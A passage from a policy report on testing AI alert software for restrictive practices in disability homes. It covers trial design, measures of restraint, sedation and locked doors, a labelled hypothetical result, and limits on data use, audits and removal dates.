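On shifts with any containment, such as restraint, seclusion or forced medication, wards with the ten changes had 26% fewer containment events than the other wards. The share of shifts with no containment did not differ. Staff returned fewer than half of the shift forms in the final phase, but the result held under most of the researchers' assumptions about the missing forms.

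Programmes in hospitals and disability services often have committed managers, train staff, use data regularly and involve the people who use the service. An assessment tool may achieve little without these features. *Scoping review of interventions that reduce mechanical restraint in the emergency department* found no significant reduction in restraint in two studies of an agitation scale used alone, but a significant reduction in most studies of training, crisis teams and separate assessment units.

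Software also can't undo restrictions that are part of the building. Dowse describes a new house where the builders had closed off the kitchen, leaving a servery window and locked doors, reasoning that "these people don't have access to the kitchen". No incoming resident had a plan that required this restriction. The provider refused to take over the house until the builders fixed the problem, which took four months.

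### What a controlled trial should measure

The trial should randomise whole homes, because a locked kitchen affects every resident and workers may treat Martin differently after getting alerts about Colin. Both groups should get the same training and the same written list of supportive responses, so that the software is the main difference between them. A stricter version would send staff in both groups the message "Check on Colin", timed by the software in one group and at random in the other. If the groups do equally well, the benefit comes from visiting Colin and the home doesn't need the prediction.

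*AI as an intervention* argues that medical AI should be judged by whether patients do better, not just by how well it predicts. The table applies that idea to restriction.

| Measure | How to count it | What a cruder count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and mechanical restraint | Uses and total minutes for each resident | One hold lasting twenty minutes |
| Seclusion | Hours, including "quiet time" that the resident cannot end | Seclusion under another name |
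| As-needed sedation | Doses of every sedating drug, from pharmacy and medication records | A switch to a drug that nobody monitors |
| Locked doors | Hours in which each resident cannot open a door he wants to use | Housemates locked out because of him |
| Outings and choices | Trips taken and cancelled; refusals that staff respected | A resident who is calm because he never goes anywhere |
| Injuries | Separate totals for residents and staff, from medical records where possible | Harm that moves from one group to the other |
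| False alerts | Number per resident per day | One resident who sets off most of them |

Locked-door hours should be counted separately for each resident. Dowse gives the example of James, who tries to reach a playground across a busy highway. Staff sometimes lock the front door, but the people he stays with have a key, so the hours count only for him. In many homes nobody would think to report the lock. Sánchez-Gómez, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing structural restrictive practices in disability support organizations*, point out that rules applied to everyone can become so normal that they go unnoticed. A sensor on the lock could record these hours without monitoring any person.

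Staff reports are a poor source of data on sedation. Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared American nursing homes' own assessments with insurance claims. The homes reported only 88% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in the claims. Only 55% of the schizophrenia diagnoses they reported had a matching claim. These diagnoses exempted a home's antipsychotic use from its public quality rating. A disability home might similarly be tempted to seek a diagnosis that allows it to classify chemical restraint as treatment.

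If a trial measures only one restriction, staff may replace it with another. American nursing homes that had to publish their use of physical restraint then gave more antipsychotics to residents with severe cognitive impairment, according to I Advance Senior Care's *Chemical restraint replaces physical restraint in SNFs*. *Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications* suggests that when regulators later pressed homes to cut antipsychotics, prescribing increased for antiepileptic drugs, which regulators did not monitor.

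### When incidents fall and sedation rises

Suppose researchers randomise 24 homes with four residents each. Twelve homes get alerts, and twelve get only the training and the list of responses. The table shows invented monthly averages per resident.

| | Alert homes, before | Alert homes, during | Comparison homes, before | Comparison homes, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
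| Physical holds | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| As-needed sedative doses | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Hours locked out of the kitchen | 150 | 210 | 150 | 150 |
| Outings | 12 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise 30% fewer incidents and 30% fewer holds, but that would leave out the harms. Each month, residents in the alert homes had on average one fewer incident than those in the other homes, but 2.2 more doses of sedative, 60 more hours locked out of the kitchen and three fewer outings. That is 11 extra doses for every hold avoided. The sedation may explain much of the fall in incidents, because sedated residents are less likely to hit anyone.

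The averages also don't show which residents got the sedatives. Suppose 40 of the 48 residents in the alert homes had no change in their doses and the other eight each got 12 more a month. The typical resident would seem unharmed, but Colin might be one of the eight.

The system should be judged a failure because restriction, the main outcome, rose. The forecasts may still have been accurate, since a correct warning can lead staff to give a sedative just as easily as a false one, so a better model would not necessarily help. The provider should switch off the alerts, arrange medication reviews for the eight residents and check that their doses come down, because staff might keep giving more sedatives after the software is off. Sending the forecasts to a behaviour specialist instead of the worker on shift might work better, but that would need its own trial.

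With 12 homes in each group, one doctor who prescribes freely could account for much of the rise, so the researchers should look at each home separately. Even if the rise were due to chance, the trial would not have shown that the software reduces restriction, which was the reason for installing it.

The decision would be harder if injuries to housemates had also halved, because the housemates' families would have good reason to want the alerts kept. The provider should first check whether a second evening worker or better matching of residents would protect the housemates without sedating anyone.

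### Limits on what staff do with an alert

First, staff should never restrict someone because of an alert alone, but only after seeing a danger themselves and writing down what they saw. This is meant to stop the agency worker from sedating Colin because of a message on her phone, while still letting her pull him back from a busy road. She could get round the rule by writing "appeared agitated", and the alert may lead her to believe it. A manager could also respond to a run of Thursday alerts by locking the kitchen every Thursday. Someone should therefore compare how often staff restrict residents just after an alert with how often they do so at similar times without one, and check the notes for identical wording.

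A written list of supportive responses would help a worker who doesn't know what else to do. In the Australian forensic trial, such a list more than doubled the odds that nurses used a recommended response, though they kept using the discouraged ones. Florisse and colleagues reported that staff on the Dutch ward where seclusion became longer had risk scores and de-escalation training, yet provided one-to-one support 25 times, compared with 26 before. Workers can also tick "offered quiet activity" and give the sedative two minutes later. The plan should therefore set the order of responses and a minimum wait before the sedative, which auditors can check against the times on the medication chart. Griffith and colleagues suggest giving patients more say in the recommended responses, and Colin could choose some of his from pictures.

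The resident also needs an off switch, so that the home doesn't monitor someone who objects. For a wristband, this could be a clasp that Colin can open, and for software that reads his notes, it could be a card that he hands to staff. The switch should stop the software from scoring him as well as stopping the alerts. But staff might put the band back on while he sleeps, or decide that he can't go swimming without it. The home should record when he switches the system off and whether he misses more outings on those days.

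### Limits on what happens to the data

Deletion dates prevent an old risk score from staying on Colin's record after a dentist has treated his tooth. A home might delete raw sensor readings after one month and individual alerts after three, keeping only monthly totals without names for auditors. If someone complains or alleges abuse, it should keep the relevant records until the investigation ends. A home could easily evade these limits by copying "high risk" into a behaviour support plan before the score expires. The vendor may also keep backups, or a model trained on the data, so the deletion dates should apply to the vendor too.

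The home should not reuse the data for funding, discipline or policing. If funding depends on the scores, a provider gains when a resident looks dangerous, and a resident with low scores may lose the support that keeps him calm. If managers use the data to discipline staff, workers may record less, and Ellie's case shows that the wrong people may get the blame. But a complete ban on disciplinary use would protect a worker who hits residents, so evidence of abuse should go to an outside investigator. A provider's promise also can't override a court order for the data. Prompt deletion is better protection, as long as the provider does it routinely and not after the police ask for the data.

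Outside audits keep the provider from being the only judge of whether these limits work. An audit is easier to evade if the provider pays for it, prepares the sample and knows when the auditor is coming, so auditors should choose the homes and dates themselves. They should compare alerts with pharmacy records, rosters and door logs, and also visit the homes. In Ellie's home, senior staff on an unannounced visit found her bedroom locked and the key in the office. Her workers thought the lock was justified because she became anxious when others went into her room. The key now hangs on her door.

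### Switching it off

The provider should set a date on which it will remove the system unless restriction has fallen compared with similar homes. This prevents a home from keeping software only because it has paid for it and trained its staff. The NDIS Commission (2025) already expects behaviour support plans to include a step-by-step process for reducing restrictive practices that providers can monitor and evaluate.

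Few organisations seem to have practised removing an AI system. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models. A provider can evade an end date by extending the trial because staff are still learning, or by installing a new version and restarting the clock. So the system should switch off by default on the chosen date, and continuing should need approval from someone outside the company. The provider should also remove the equipment, because residents can't tell whether a camera is on. After the South Australian pilot ended, the cameras stayed up but were not operating.

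### Cost and staffing

Few providers could run such a trial alone. A company with three houses can't learn much by randomising them, and independent observers are expensive. It would make more sense for a regulator or research funder to organise one trial across many providers, with vendors contributing to the cost but not controlling the results. A small provider could still review its existing records, run the software silently and set a removal date. Some devices need less testing than this, and a bed alarm that a resident has asked for after falling twice probably doesn't need a randomised trial.

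Measurement can also take staff away from residents. Dowse acknowledges that approving, monitoring and reporting restrictive practices can already be a significant burden for providers. The trial should therefore rely on existing records, such as pharmacy deliveries, rosters and outing diaries, and ask workers to fill in as little as possible.

The alternatives also cost money. A home has to cover shifts while staff attend seven days of training, and may have to train their replacements when they leave. In one randomised study that the Commission reviewed, a specialist behaviour team increased overall costs and did not reduce irritability. However, some of the evidence on mindfulness-based PBS shows savings on extra staffing.

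Providers may reply that they can't find workers at any price, so the choice is between software and nothing. This may be true in some places, and the trial could help to show whether it is. But where staff are available, the software is not obviously cheaper. If an hour of support costs $60, the money spent on the South Australian pilot would have bought almost 14,000 hours, or about 19 hours a day at each site for a year. A routine rollout would presumably cost less than a pilot with an evaluation, but it would still need workers to respond.

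Homes should keep their usual rosters during the trial, because adding a worker to each home would not show how the software performs with usual staffing. If a home will have one worker on Saturdays, the trial should test the alerts at that staffing level. Researchers should report shifts with one worker separately.
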